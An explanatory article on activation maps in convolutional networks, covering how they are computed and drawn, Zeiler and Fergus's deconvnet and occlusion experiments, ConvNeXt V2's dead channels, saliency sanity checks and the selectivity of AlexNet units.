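# Activation maps: reading what a convolutional network computes on a given image

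## How an activation map is computed and drawn

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from examples to process images and, less often, sound or video. It works in stages called layers, each of which takes in a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers and puts out another. The first stack is the picture, with one grid each for red, green and blue. An activation map is one grid from a later stack, which the network computes afresh for every picture. Many papers call it a feature map, and *In situ TensorView* (2018), which describes a visualization tool for such networks, uses "activations" and "feature maps" interchangeably.

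Anyone who has the network can print these grids as small pictures. The arithmetic behind them is simple and undisputed, but papers differ on how to interpret them. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), another visualization tool, relies on the obvious reading, that a bright spot means the network has found something there and a dark map means it has not, on the ground that in most networks a grid takes high values only when some feature is present in the input. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) argues that a single filter in a trained network does not usually match a single concept that a person would name, because the evidence spreads over many grids and layers. *What is Missing?* (2026) documents grids whose values rise when something is missing from the picture.

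### From a picture to a stack of maps

A convolutional layer contains a set of kernels, or filters. A kernel is a small array of learned weights, often three by three. The layer places the kernel over one corner of its input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, sums the products, adds a learned number called the bias, and records the total. It repeats this at every position. The totals from each kernel form a new grid, so a layer with 32 kernels produces 32 grids.

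For kernel k, the total at row i and column j is

$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} w_k(u,v,c)\; x(si+u,\; sj+v,\; c)$$

Here x is the incoming stack, c indexes the grids in that stack, u and v index the rows and columns of the kernel, w_k holds the weights and b_k is the bias. The stride s is the distance the kernel moves at each step. With a stride of 2, the kernel skips every other position, so the new grid is about half as wide and half as high.

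The total z is the pre-activation, and it can be negative. Layers usually pass it through an activation function before the next layer gets it. The commonest choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$a_k(i,j) = \max(0,\; z_k(i,j))$$

Without some such bend, a pile of convolutional layers would amount to one large linear formula.

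A unit is one kernel applied at one position, so it yields a single number for a given image. A channel is all the units that share a kernel, and its activation map is the grid of their values for one input. *CNN Explainer* (2020), an interactive web tool for students, uses "neuron" for an entire channel, but elsewhere the word can mean one unit.

For a sense of scale, Deep Learning with Python's chapter *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* works with a small network that tells cats from dogs in pictures of 180×180 pixels. Its first layer has 32 kernels, each 3×3 and three deep to match the three colours. That makes 27 weights and a bias apiece, or 896 learned numbers altogether. From one photograph of a cat these 896 numbers yield 32 maps of 178×178, which is just over a million activations. (The maps are two rows and two columns short because the kernel cannot hang over the edge. Many networks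 avoid the loss by padding the input with a border of zeros.)

Next, a pooling layer divides each map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each block, shrinking the map from 178×178 to 89×89. It processes each channel separately and has no weights. Pooling discards the position of the largest value within its block. The network alternates convolution and pooling until its fifth convolutional layer, which outputs 512 maps of size 7×7. A final pooling step averages each of these maps to one number, and the network uses those 512 averages to classify the image as a cat or a dog.

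Units deep in the network depend on much more of the picture than a 3×3 patch. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain how to find out how much. A unit depends on a small patch of the layer below, the numbers in that patch depend on patches one layer further down, and so on down to the pixels. The region of the picture reached this way is the unit's receptive field. (Some papers use the term only for the patch in the layer directly below. The 5×5 or 7×7 windows in *In situ TensorView* are patches of this kind.) For the cat-and-dog network, the calculation is as follows.

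| Convolutional layer | Number of maps | Size of each map | Receptive field of a unit, in pixels | Distance between neighbouring receptive fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 178×178 | 3×3 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 87×87 | 8×8 | 2 |
| 3 | 128 | 41×41 | 18×18 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 18×18 | 38×38 | 8 |
| 5 | 512 | 7×7 | 78×78 | 16 |

So a unit in the fifth layer has a receptive field that spans 78 of the 180 pixels in each direction, and its neighbour's field covers mostly the same pixels. Pixels outside the receptive field cannot change the unit's value, but a few pixels inside it may determine nearly all of that value.

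### One edge, worked by hand

For example, suppose a 5×5-pixel picture has 0 0 0 1 1 in every row, where 0 is black and 1 is white. It has one vertical edge, between the third and fourth columns. The kernel is 3×3 with −1 0 1 in every row, and the convolution has no bias, a stride of 1 and no padding.

With the kernel at the far left, each of its three rows covers 0 0 0, so the total is 0. One step to the right, each row covers 0 0 1 and gives (−1)·0 + 0·0 + 1·1 = 1, so the total is 3. After another step, each row covers 0 1 1 and the total is again 3. Moving the kernel down gives the same totals because all rows of the picture are identical. The map is therefore 3×3, with 0 3 3 in every row, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. Two columns of the map are nonzero, although the edge has no width in the picture, because the kernel straddles the edge in two positions.

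If the contrast is reversed, so that every row is 1 1 1 0 0, the same steps give 0 −3 −3, which ReLU turns into 0 0 0. Mathematical software may give these sums with the opposite signs, because mathematical convolution first rotates the kernel by 180 degrees, a step that neural-network libraries skip. The table includes a few more pictures.

| Every row of the picture | Pre-activations | After ReLU |
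|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 (white on the right) | 0 3 3 | 0 3 3 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 (white on the left) | 0 −3 −3 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 (all black) | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 (all white) | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 0 (a white line) | 3 0 −3 | 3 0 0 |

The same kernel produced all these maps, which differ because the pictures differ. Each map therefore shows how a channel responds to one picture, so we need more than one picture to learn what the channel does in general.

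Zeros in the final map can have different causes. A sharp edge with white on the left produces the same final map as an all-black picture. The white line produces two adjacent zeros for different reasons. In the middle position, the line falls under the kernel's zero weights, while in the right-hand position, the total was −3 and ReLU replaced it with 0. Someone who sees only the finished map can't tell these cases apart. The layer as a whole need not have lost any information, since a second channel with the mirrored kernel, 1 0 −1, would produce 0 3 3 for the reversed edge. That response would appear only in the second channel's map.

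ReLU causes part of this. Spielman and Zwolak list a variant called leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. With a constant of 0.01, the reversed edge would give 0 −0.03 −0.03, which is faint but distinguishable from a blank wall.

The bias also affects what a map shows. If the pixels lie between 0 and 1, the weighted sum in this example is at most 3, so with a bias of −4 the channel gives zero for every possible picture. Something similar, called "dying ReLU", happens in training when a unit gets stuck at zero. People who train networks watch for maps that stay black over many different inputs, and they may suspect that the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was too high. With a bias of +3, a blank picture gives 3 3 3 and the reversed edge gives 3 0 0. The blank picture is then bright all over and the edge makes a dark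 patch, which is the opposite of the usual reading. *What is Missing?* finds that many channels in ordinary image classifiers behave similarly.

### Weights, activations and contributions

Published figures can show any of three different quantities. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, and its neurons, roughly, to the registers or variables that hold the program's values. On that comparison, an activation is the value one register holds during one run. The activations depend on the input image, while the weights are the same for every image.

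Weights are easy to view only in the first layer, where each kernel has three channels and can be shown as a small colour image. In the second layer of the cat-and-dog network, each kernel is 3×3×32, and 32 channels don't fit in one colour image. This is one reason why reading the weights of hidden layers requires separate methods. But a channel's activation map for one image is a two-dimensional grid at any depth, so it can always be displayed as a picture.

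A contribution is an input channel's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the next unit. For example, a unit in the next layer might take input from three channels at a single position, with activations of 9, 3 and 1 and weights of 0, 2 and −4. The contributions are then 0, 6 and −4, and with no bias the pre-activation is 2. The channel with the brightest map has no effect on this unit, while the faintest cancels two thirds of what the middle one adds. In another unit with different weights, the same 9 might determine most of the pre-activation. Brightness in an activation map is therefore a poor guide to how the rest of the network uses the value without the outgoing weights.

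With a 3×3 kernel, each input channel contributes a sum of nine products, each a weight times an input value. *CNN Explainer* shows these sums when a student clicks on an output channel. It slides the kernel over each input map separately and draws one intermediate grid per map. Adding these grids and the bias gives the output channel's pre-activations.

Several other kinds of picture look like activation maps and often appear next to them. A feature visualization is an artificial image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes how to make one by adjusting the pixels, with the network's weights frozen, until a chosen unit or channel responds as strongly as possible. An activation map is computed from an existing picture instead. A saliency map marks the input pixels that most influence the network's output, whereas an activation map records values inside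 the network whether or not they affect that output. A class activation map is a sum of many activation maps, each weighted by its importance for one answer, such as "cat", so it describes a class rather than a single channel.

### From numbers to colours

The grid itself has no colours. Somebody has to choose them, and the choice can change what a viewer believes about the network.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) draws a whole layer at once. It takes a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and shows the fifth convolutional layer as 256 greyscale pictures of 13×13, tiled in a 16×16 grid. Each tile keeps the layout of the input, so its top left corresponds to the top left of the photograph. The order of the tiles is arbitrary, so neighbouring tiles have no special relation. Channel numbers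 don't correspond between networks either. *Deep Learning with Python* prints the sixth channel of a network's first layer, which looks like a diagonal edge detector, and warns that readers who run the code may see something else there because training doesn't produce the same kernels every time.

The most important choice in drawing a map is how to scale its values. Suppose that one channel's map has 0 3 3 in every row, as in the worked example, and that another's, a hundred times weaker, has 0 0.03 0.03. *Deep Learning with Python* scales each map separately. Its code subtracts the map's mean, divides by the map's standard deviation, multiplies by 64, adds 128 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. The first map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so its zeros become 37 and its threes become 173. The second has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about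 0.0141, so its values also become 37 and 173, and the two pictures are identical. On a common scale, with 0 as black and 3 as white, the weaker map would reach less than 3 out of 255 and look black.

The same code also draws zero in different shades, depending on what else is in the map. It leaves a map of all zeros unchanged, so they stay at 0. In a 7×7 map with 48 zeros and a single value of 0.001, the 0.001 becomes 255, the top of the scale, and the zeros become 118, near the middle. A zero activation can therefore appear as 0, 37 or 118 in the same figure.

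Scaling each map to its own maximum keeps the weaker channels visible. In a layer with a few very strong channels, a common scale turns most of the tiles black and hides their patterns. But separate scaling shows only where a channel responds most, and a reader may wrongly take a bright cell as a sign of a strong response. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser et al., 2025) describes a bird classifier that decides by a handful of channels, one of which detects red eyes. In a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, a black bird, the red eye was pale and hard to see, so the channel hardly responded and the classifier could not separate the bird from other black species. If that channel's map were scaled to its own maximum, its strongest cell would be as bright as the strongest cell of any other map, even though the classifier got almost nothing from the channel. The paper also notes that heatmaps generally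 convey no notion of certainty.

*CNN Explainer* offers a compromise. It colours activations from red to blue with white fixed at zero, and lets the user change which group of layers the colour range applies to. It also keeps a legend on screen and gives the weights a separate yellow-to-green scale to distinguish them from activations. Its forerunner *CNN 101* (2020) also let users control the colouring of each block of layers. Fixing white at zero makes zeros look the same in every map, but a weak channel still looks pale on a shared range.

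A 13×13 map is too small to study, so figures often enlarge it and lay it over the photograph. The network that Yosinski and colleagues used takes images of 227×227 pixels, so each cell has to fill a square about 17 pixels across. Some figures leave the squares visible, and others smooth them, commonly with bilinear interpolation, which draws a ramp between neighbouring cells. Halfway between a 0 and a 3 it puts 1.5, a value that no unit produced. A single active cell becomes a soft blob about 35 pixels wide, whose outline doesn't follow anything in the photograph. Enlarging a map this much makes a coarse measurement look like a fine one. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses the same method on microscope images, with a rainbow-like colour scale, but only doubles its maps from 64×64 to 128×128, which adds little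 false detail.

Stretching an activation map over the picture can also shift activations away from the regions that produced them. In the cat-and-dog network, stretching places the 7×7 cells of the fifth layer about 26 pixels apart, but the units' receptive fields are only 16 pixels apart, as the table above shows. The top left unit's receptive field is centred about 39 pixels from the top and left edges, but the overlay places its cell about 13 pixels from them. This happens because the layers have no padding, so each one loses a margin around its edges.

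Some figures show only the part of a map above a threshold, and the choice of scale again affects what is visible. A fixed threshold of 2 keeps the threes in the strong map of the earlier example but removes the weak map entirely. A threshold at half of each map's maximum keeps the same six cells in both. Either threshold reduces a graded response to shown or hidden, so a cell just below the threshold looks the same as a cell at zero.

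A figure can plot values from before or after ReLU. The reversed edge has 0 −3 −3 before and 0 0 0 after. On the red-to-blue scale of *CNN Explainer*, the values before ReLU appear as two strongly coloured columns, and the map after ReLU is white all over. On a greyscale that runs from the lowest value to the highest, the −3s before ReLU are black and the 0 is white, so the brightest part is the left-hand column, where the kernel covered only plain white. Summary numbers also depend on which values are used. *ChannelExplorer*, for example, can summarise a map by the average absolute value of its cells. The edge scores 2 both before and after ReLU, while its reverse scores 2 before and 0 after, the same as a blank wall.

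## Zeiler and Fergus's ImageNet network: tracing responses back to pixels and finding faults

Laying a small activation map over a photograph shows roughly where a channel responded, but not what it responded to. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, proposed tracing a single response back through the layers to produce a pattern of pixels. Several practices in later research come from this study, such as sorting photographs by how strongly they excite a channel, or covering part of a picture to see whether the response falls.

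Their network closely follows AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It has five convolutional layers, and the maps in the fifth are 13×13. The kernel sizes and strides give each unit in that layer a receptive field of 139×139 pixels in a 224×224 picture. A bright cell therefore doesn't show which part of this large square the channel responded to.

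### Running the network in reverse

Zeiler and Fergus trace a response with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which reuses the trained kernels and is not itself trained. They first run a photograph through the convolutional network. Then they pick one activation, set all the others in that layer to zero, and repeat three steps for each layer back to the pixels.

1. *Unpool.* Since pooling discards the position of each block's largest number, the deconvnet stores that position during the normal run, in what Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. If a block has 0 3 in its top row and 1 2 in its bottom row, pooling passes on the 3 and the switch records "top right". On the way back, whatever value arrives for that block goes to the top right, and the other three cells get zero.
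2. *Rectify.* Negative values become zero, as they do in the forward direction.
3. *Filter.* Each remaining value stamps a copy of its kernel, multiplied by that value, onto the layer below, and overlapping copies add up. This is convolution with the transposed kernel, which in practice means flipping the kernel vertically and horizontally before sliding it.

The edge detector from the previous section shows what the last step does. A picture with white on the right gave a map with 0 3 3 in every row. If we keep only the 3 in the centre and set the other cells to zero, the transposed kernel writes −3 0 3 into each of the three rows of pixels it covered. This makes a dark stripe beside a light one, which looks like the edge. The picture of a white line gave 3 0 0, and the projection from its 3 is also −3 0 3, one pixel further left, because a first-layer projection is always a copy of the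 kernel, whatever was in the photograph.

In higher layers, copies of many kernels combine, and the switches determine where each copy goes. The switches come from one photograph, so the projection takes on that photograph's layout. In a network without pooling, a channel's projections from different photographs would differ only in strength and position. Zeiler and Fergus describe each of their network's projections as resembling a small piece of the original photograph, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation.

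### The nine strongest responses

Zeiler and Fergus chose channels at random and searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for each channel's nine strongest activations. They projected each activation back to pixels separately and printed the projections next to the patches of photograph they came from.

Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer channels responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Fourth-layer channels were more specific to particular classes, and some responded to dog faces or birds' legs. Fifth-layer channels responded to whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed the grass in the background, so Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the channel responds to grass rather than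 to the objects in front of it.

They also shifted and rescaled five photographs slightly. This changed the first layer's activations drastically and those near the top much less, which agrees with the displays, where poses vary more in the higher layers.

Choosing the channels at random guards against showing only the tidy ones, but the displays include only each channel's nine strongest responses. A fifth-layer channel produces 169 values per photograph, or about 8.5 million over the whole validation set, so the displays show roughly one response in a million. They leave out how a channel behaves at ordinary strengths.

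### The grey square

A bright spot on a dog's face shows only how the channel responds when the face is present. If the channel detects faces, its response should fall when the face is missing and hold up when something else is missing. Zeiler and Fergus tested this by sliding a grey square over a photograph and rerunning the network at each position. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the activity, summed over all cells, of the fifth-layer map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

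In one of their three printed examples, a photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest map's projection showed the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian" both dropped. With the face covered and a ball still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

In the other two photographs, the strongest map responded to something other than what the classification mainly depended on. In one labelled "car wheel", the map responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the other, labelled "Afghan hound", the map responded to faces, but the classifier was most sensitive to the dog. Covering parts of a picture with the square shows which parts a map depends on, but finding out what depends on the map would require switching off its channel, which Zeiler and Fergus did not do.

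The occlusion test has limits. A grey square hides part of the picture but also adds four edges. Comparing positions helps, because the square has edges wherever it is placed, yet the response collapsed at only some positions. Covering a face hides the eyes, fur and nose together, so the drop can't show which of them mattered. Zeiler and Fergus also took the drops as validating their other projections, but three photographs are limited evidence for that.

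In a second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus masked smaller parts. They covered the same part, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs facing the camera and noted which activations rose and which fell. If the network processes left eyes the same way in each photograph, the same activations should change in the same direction in all five. Their score measures disagreement, so lower means more consistent. In the fifth layer it was 0.067 for right eyes, 0.069 for left eyes and 0.079 for noses, compared with 0.107 for parts chosen at random. In the seventh layer the gap was much smaller, with 0.068 to 0.069 for eyes and noses and 0.073 for random parts. This is some evidence that the fifth layer tracks parts of faces, but it comes from five dogs, and the score covers the whole layer rather than individual channels.

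The occlusion test itself outlived the network. Batra's university course slides, for instance, teach it under the name "occlusion maps".

### Faults in AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus also inspected a copy of AlexNet, looking directly at the kernels in the first layer and at deconvnet projections in the second. Many first-layer kernels matched very fine or very coarse patterns, and few matched anything in between. The second-layer projections contained false patterns, known as aliasing, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's stride of 4. If stripes repeat every 5 pixels and a kernel is applied only every 4 pixels, its responses repeat every 20 pixels, as if the stripes were four times as wide.

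Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first layer's kernels from 11×11 to 7×7 and reduced the stride from 4 to 2. The new kernels were more distinct, fewer were "dead", and the false patterns in the second layer disappeared. The errors on the validation photographs are below. "Top-5" counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Top-1 error, % | Top-5 error, % |
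|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Krizhevsky and colleagues reported it | 40.7 | 18.2 |
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Their revised network | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| The revised network with more channels in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5 | 16.0 |

The new kernels and stride may not account for all of the improvement from 18.1% to 16.5%. AlexNet's third, fourth and fifth layers were only partially connected because Krizhevsky and colleagues had split the network across two graphics processors. In the 2014 version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus list full connections in those layers as another difference. Adding channels, which required no inspection, improved the result by another half a point (last row of the table).

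Zeiler and Fergus also changed the training after seeing that a few first-layer kernels had grown to dominate the rest. They scaled back any kernel whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1. At intervals during training, they projected each channel's strongest activation back to pixels and saw that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

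### Dead and saturated channels in ConvNeXt V2

Ten years later, Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNeXt V2*, found a fault by looking directly at the activation maps. They wanted ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to learn from pictures without labels. They hid 60% of each picture, trained the network to fill in the missing parts, and then trained it further with labels. Pretraining this way had helped transformers, another type of network, but ConvNeXt reached 83.7% accuracy with it, compared with 83.8% after longer training on labels alone.

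Woo and colleagues drew 64 channels of the network as small squares. Many of the maps were dead (dark all over) or saturated (bright all over), and many others repeated one another. The problem was mainly in the layers that expand the number of channels inside each block. Readers can spot a dead channel without deciding what it detects, which is the hardest part of reading activation maps.

A few dozen squares could still mislead, so Woo and colleagues measured the repetition on 1,000 validation pictures. They wrote each map as one long list of numbers, X, and averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of the C channels in a layer:

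$$d = \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{1-\cos(X_i,\,X_j)}{2}$$

The distance between two maps is 0 if they have the same pattern, even if one is a hundred times stronger, and 0.5 if they are never active in the same cell. In the network that had learned to fill in pictures, the average distance was low through much of its depth. When Woo and colleagues trained the same design on labels alone, the average distance fell only in the final layers.

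Their remedy, global response normalization, strengthens the channels with the largest responses relative to the others. It computes the size of each map (the square root of the sum of its squared values), divides that by the average size across channels, and multiplies the map by the result. With three maps of sizes 6, 2 and 1, the average is 3, so the layer doubles the first map and shrinks the others to two thirds and one third of their original values. It then scales these maps by a learned amount and adds them to the originals. After this change, the distances stayed high at every depth and accuracy rose.

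| ConvNeXt, base size | Labels only | Filling in pictures, then labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new layer | 83.8% | 83.7% |
| With the new layer | 84.3% | 84.6% |

The layer also raised accuracy by half a point in training on labels alone, where the repetition was much milder, so removing the repetition probably doesn't explain the layer's whole benefit in the base-sized network. The case for that explanation is stronger in a larger version, where the layer added 1.2 points after training to fill in pictures and 0.2 with labels only. When Woo and colleagues added the layer only for the final training with labels, accuracy was 80.6%, worse than leaving it out.

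*BenthicDINO* (2026), which trains a network on sonar images, cites ConvNeXt V2 for the problem of dying channels and uses the same layer to prevent it.

### Projections from untrained networks

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) connected the deconvnet with a simpler method, which computes the gradient of the output, meaning how much the output would change with a small change in each pixel. The two methods differ mainly in how they pass values back through a ReLU. The gradient method passes a value back wherever the unit was active in the forward run, while the deconvnet ignores the forward run at this step and passes back any positive value. Guided backpropagation, a later hybrid, passes a value back only if it is positive and the unit was active in the forward run.

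| Pre-activation in the forward run | Value arriving from above | Gradient passes | Deconvnet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus tried using the forward run's pattern of active units for this step and found the pictures much less clear. So they chose their method partly for clarity, which doesn't guarantee that the pictures are faithful to what the network computes.

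In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the projection depends on which activation is chosen. They ran a photograph through AlexNet and kept the switches. Then they projected from the most active neuron, from a random neuron, and from a random mixture of all the neurons. The resulting images barely differed, especially in the deeper layers, because the photograph's layout, stored in the switches, determined most of the result. They could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's network, and their projections were less sharp than the originals, so the effect might have been weaker in that network.

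Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained how this can happen even with random kernels. Take a patch of the picture, y, and many kernels w whose weights are random draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation c. Now average them, counting each kernel that responds negatively to the patch as zero:

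$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w\cdot y > 0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The kernels counted all point at least slightly towards the patch y. Their components in other directions cancel, so their sum is a rescaled copy of y. Guided backpropagation adds up kernels in this way, so it reconstructs the image patch by patch. The deconvnet does nearly the same in a network with max-pooling, because a unit that responded usually has a higher value than neighbours that did not, so the switches mostly mark places where a kernel responded.

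Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a small network with 256 random kernels, the deconvnet produced noise, but the cat appeared once they added max-pooling. In an untrained copy of VGG-16, a much deeper network, the deconvnet reproduced the cat in fine detail. In a trained copy, starting from a different class score barely changed the projection. The projection also hardly changed when they altered a photograph of a panda just enough for the network to classify it as a "busby".

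In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed a general test to address the same worry. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and checked whether a method's pictures changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a close relative of the deconvnet, failed. They did not test the deconvnet itself. Guided backpropagation's pictures stayed the same when the weights were random, and they still marked most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

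The failure depends partly on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests with two objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because it marked the object that mattered and produced a visibly different result for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a method that merely redraws the picture will also seem to mark the right thing. Researchers still run the original check on new designs, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, lists fine resolution among the main strengths of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation.

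Training does affect these projections. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights one layer at a time and found that guided backpropagation removed more of the background with each trained convolutional layer. Adding the trained weights of the fully connected layers changed almost nothing. A projection can therefore show which parts of a picture get through the convolutional layers, but it is weak evidence about what a particular deep channel responds to.

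Much of the 2013 study does not depend on the projections. The forward run alone selects the nine photographs for each channel, so the photographs already represent the channel before any deconvolution, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out. The grey-square measurements also use only forward runs, and the revised AlexNet made fewer errors whether or not the second-layer pictures were faithful. The claim that the grass channel responds to grass rather than to the objects in front of it is less certain, because it came from the projections. Covering the grass in that channel's nine photographs would test it.

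## Face and dog channels in AlexNet: what a strong response shows

Zeiler and Fergus named their channels mainly from each one's nine strongest responses, which don't show what else activates a channel. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues released a viewer that runs a network nearly identical to AlexNet on webcam video and redraws the activations as the picture changes. A user can easily test what activates a channel by holding up an object, moving it or covering part of it, and watching which maps respond.

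### Faces, dogs and flowers on a webcam

The user enlarges one channel from the tiled 13×13 maps of the fifth convolutional layer. Panels beside it show the nine training patches that activated the channel most, their deconvnet projections, and nine synthetic images made to activate it.

The nine image patches that activated channel 151 most strongly all showed human faces. In the viewer, the channel also responded to a cat's face and to the faces of lions in a photograph. It kept responding when faces changed in size, pose, lighting or surroundings. Many ImageNet photographs contain faces, but ImageNet has no class for them, so nobody had trained the network to find them. Yosinski and colleagues think the network learned to do so because faces help it recognize the classes ImageNet does have. They found channels for text and shoulders in the same way.

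Channel 2 responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to the flower pattern on a blanket shown to the webcam. The synthetic images gave a partial hint of this. The channel's nine strongest patches and their projections contained no flowers, so anyone who relied on them alone would have called this a dog-face channel.

The fifth layer's responses to faces and shoulders were also steadier than the network's output probabilities. Most webcam scenes contain none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and in those scenes camera noise alone noticeably changed the probabilities.

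A webcam session is a good way to find surprises like the flowers, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Yosinski and colleagues did not count how often channel 151 missed a face or responded to something else, and a user who suspects that a channel detects faces will mostly show it faces.

### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

The webcam shows that a face can excite channel 151. Someone reading an activation map needs the reverse, which is the probability that a face is present when the channel responds. This depends on three numbers. Say that a channel "fires" at a position if its activation there exceeds some chosen threshold. The hit rate h is the share of positions with the feature at which the channel fires. The false-alarm rate f is the share of positions without the feature at which it fires anyway. The base rate b is the share of all positions that have the feature. Bayes'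 rule then gives

$$P(\text{feature}\mid\text{fires}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

$$P(\text{feature}\mid\text{silent}) = \frac{(1-h)\,b}{(1-h)\,b + (1-f)\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a feature occurs at 1% of positions and a channel has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Out of 10,000 positions (about 59 maps of 13×13), 100 have the feature, and the channel fires at 90 of them. It also fires at 198 of the other 9,900. The feature is therefore present at 90 of the 288 positions where the channel fires, or 31%. The channel is silent at 9,712 positions, and only 10 of these have the feature, or about 0.1%.

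More than two thirds of this channel's bright cells are mistakes, even though its accuracy suggests a detector. That share would be very different at other base rates.

| Share of positions with the feature | Feature present when the channel fires | Feature present when it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 83% | 1% |
| 50% | 98% | 9% |

A person testing a face channel on a webcam might have a face in view half the time. At that base rate, a face would be present 98% of the times the channel fired, and the person would be convinced that it detects faces. On ordinary photographs, where faces are rarer, the same channel would fire mostly at other things.

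Silence looks more reliable than firing in most rows of the table, in large part because the feature is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a guess of "absent" is right 99% of the time without looking at the map. A dark cell is informative only if the channel rarely misses the feature. If the hit rate were only 5%, with the same 2% false alarm rate, the chance that the feature is present at a silent position would be 0.97%, almost the same as the base rate.

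Both rates also depend on the threshold. Raising it removes both false alarms and hits, so a channel's brightest cells can be very reliable even if the channel misses nearly everything.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that a network trained only to recognize scenes develops detectors for the objects in them. They took the 60 pictures that activated a unit most strongly and asked people what the important parts had in common. If more than 75% of the pictures fitted one description, such as "lamp", the unit counted as a detector.

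In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such units are object detectors. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the responses of 233 channels in the fifth convolutional layer and 4,977 units in the two fully connected layers after it, then scored them all on several measures of selectivity. (A unit in a fully connected layer produces one number per picture instead of a map, but the question of what its response means is the same.)

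Their most instructive case is unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer, which seems at first to detect Monarch butterflies.

| Measure | What it asks | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of the 60 strongest pictures belongs to one class? | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | How far is the average response to the class above the average response to everything else? | 0.92 |
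| Maximum informedness | What is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, at the best threshold? | 0.82 |
| Hit rate at the precision threshold | What share of all Monarchs is among the 60 strongest pictures? | 0.05 |
| Localist selectivity | Does every Monarch excite the unit more than every other picture? | No |

Of the 60 pictures that activate the unit most strongly, 59 show Monarchs. Those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch pictures in the data, and the unit's response to 72 of the 1,241 was exactly zero. A picture that activates the unit as strongly as the top 60 do is therefore almost certainly of a Monarch, but one that gets a weaker response, or none, may still be.

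CCMAS divides the difference between the two averages by their sum, and it can overstate or understate a unit's selectivity. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that responds to only one picture from a class. It scores 1.0, the maximum, despite missing every other member of the class. Another responds strongly to everything and slightly more to one class. It scores 0.06, even though all its strongest pictures come from that class. In AlexNet itself, one unit in the second fully connected layer scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest pictures was the orangutan, with 14%. Of the 2,239 units sampled in that layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on CCMAS, but only 14 scored above 0.9 on precision.

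No hidden unit passed the localist test. The closest was another Monarch unit, which responded to 8% of the Monarchs more strongly than to any non-Monarch picture.

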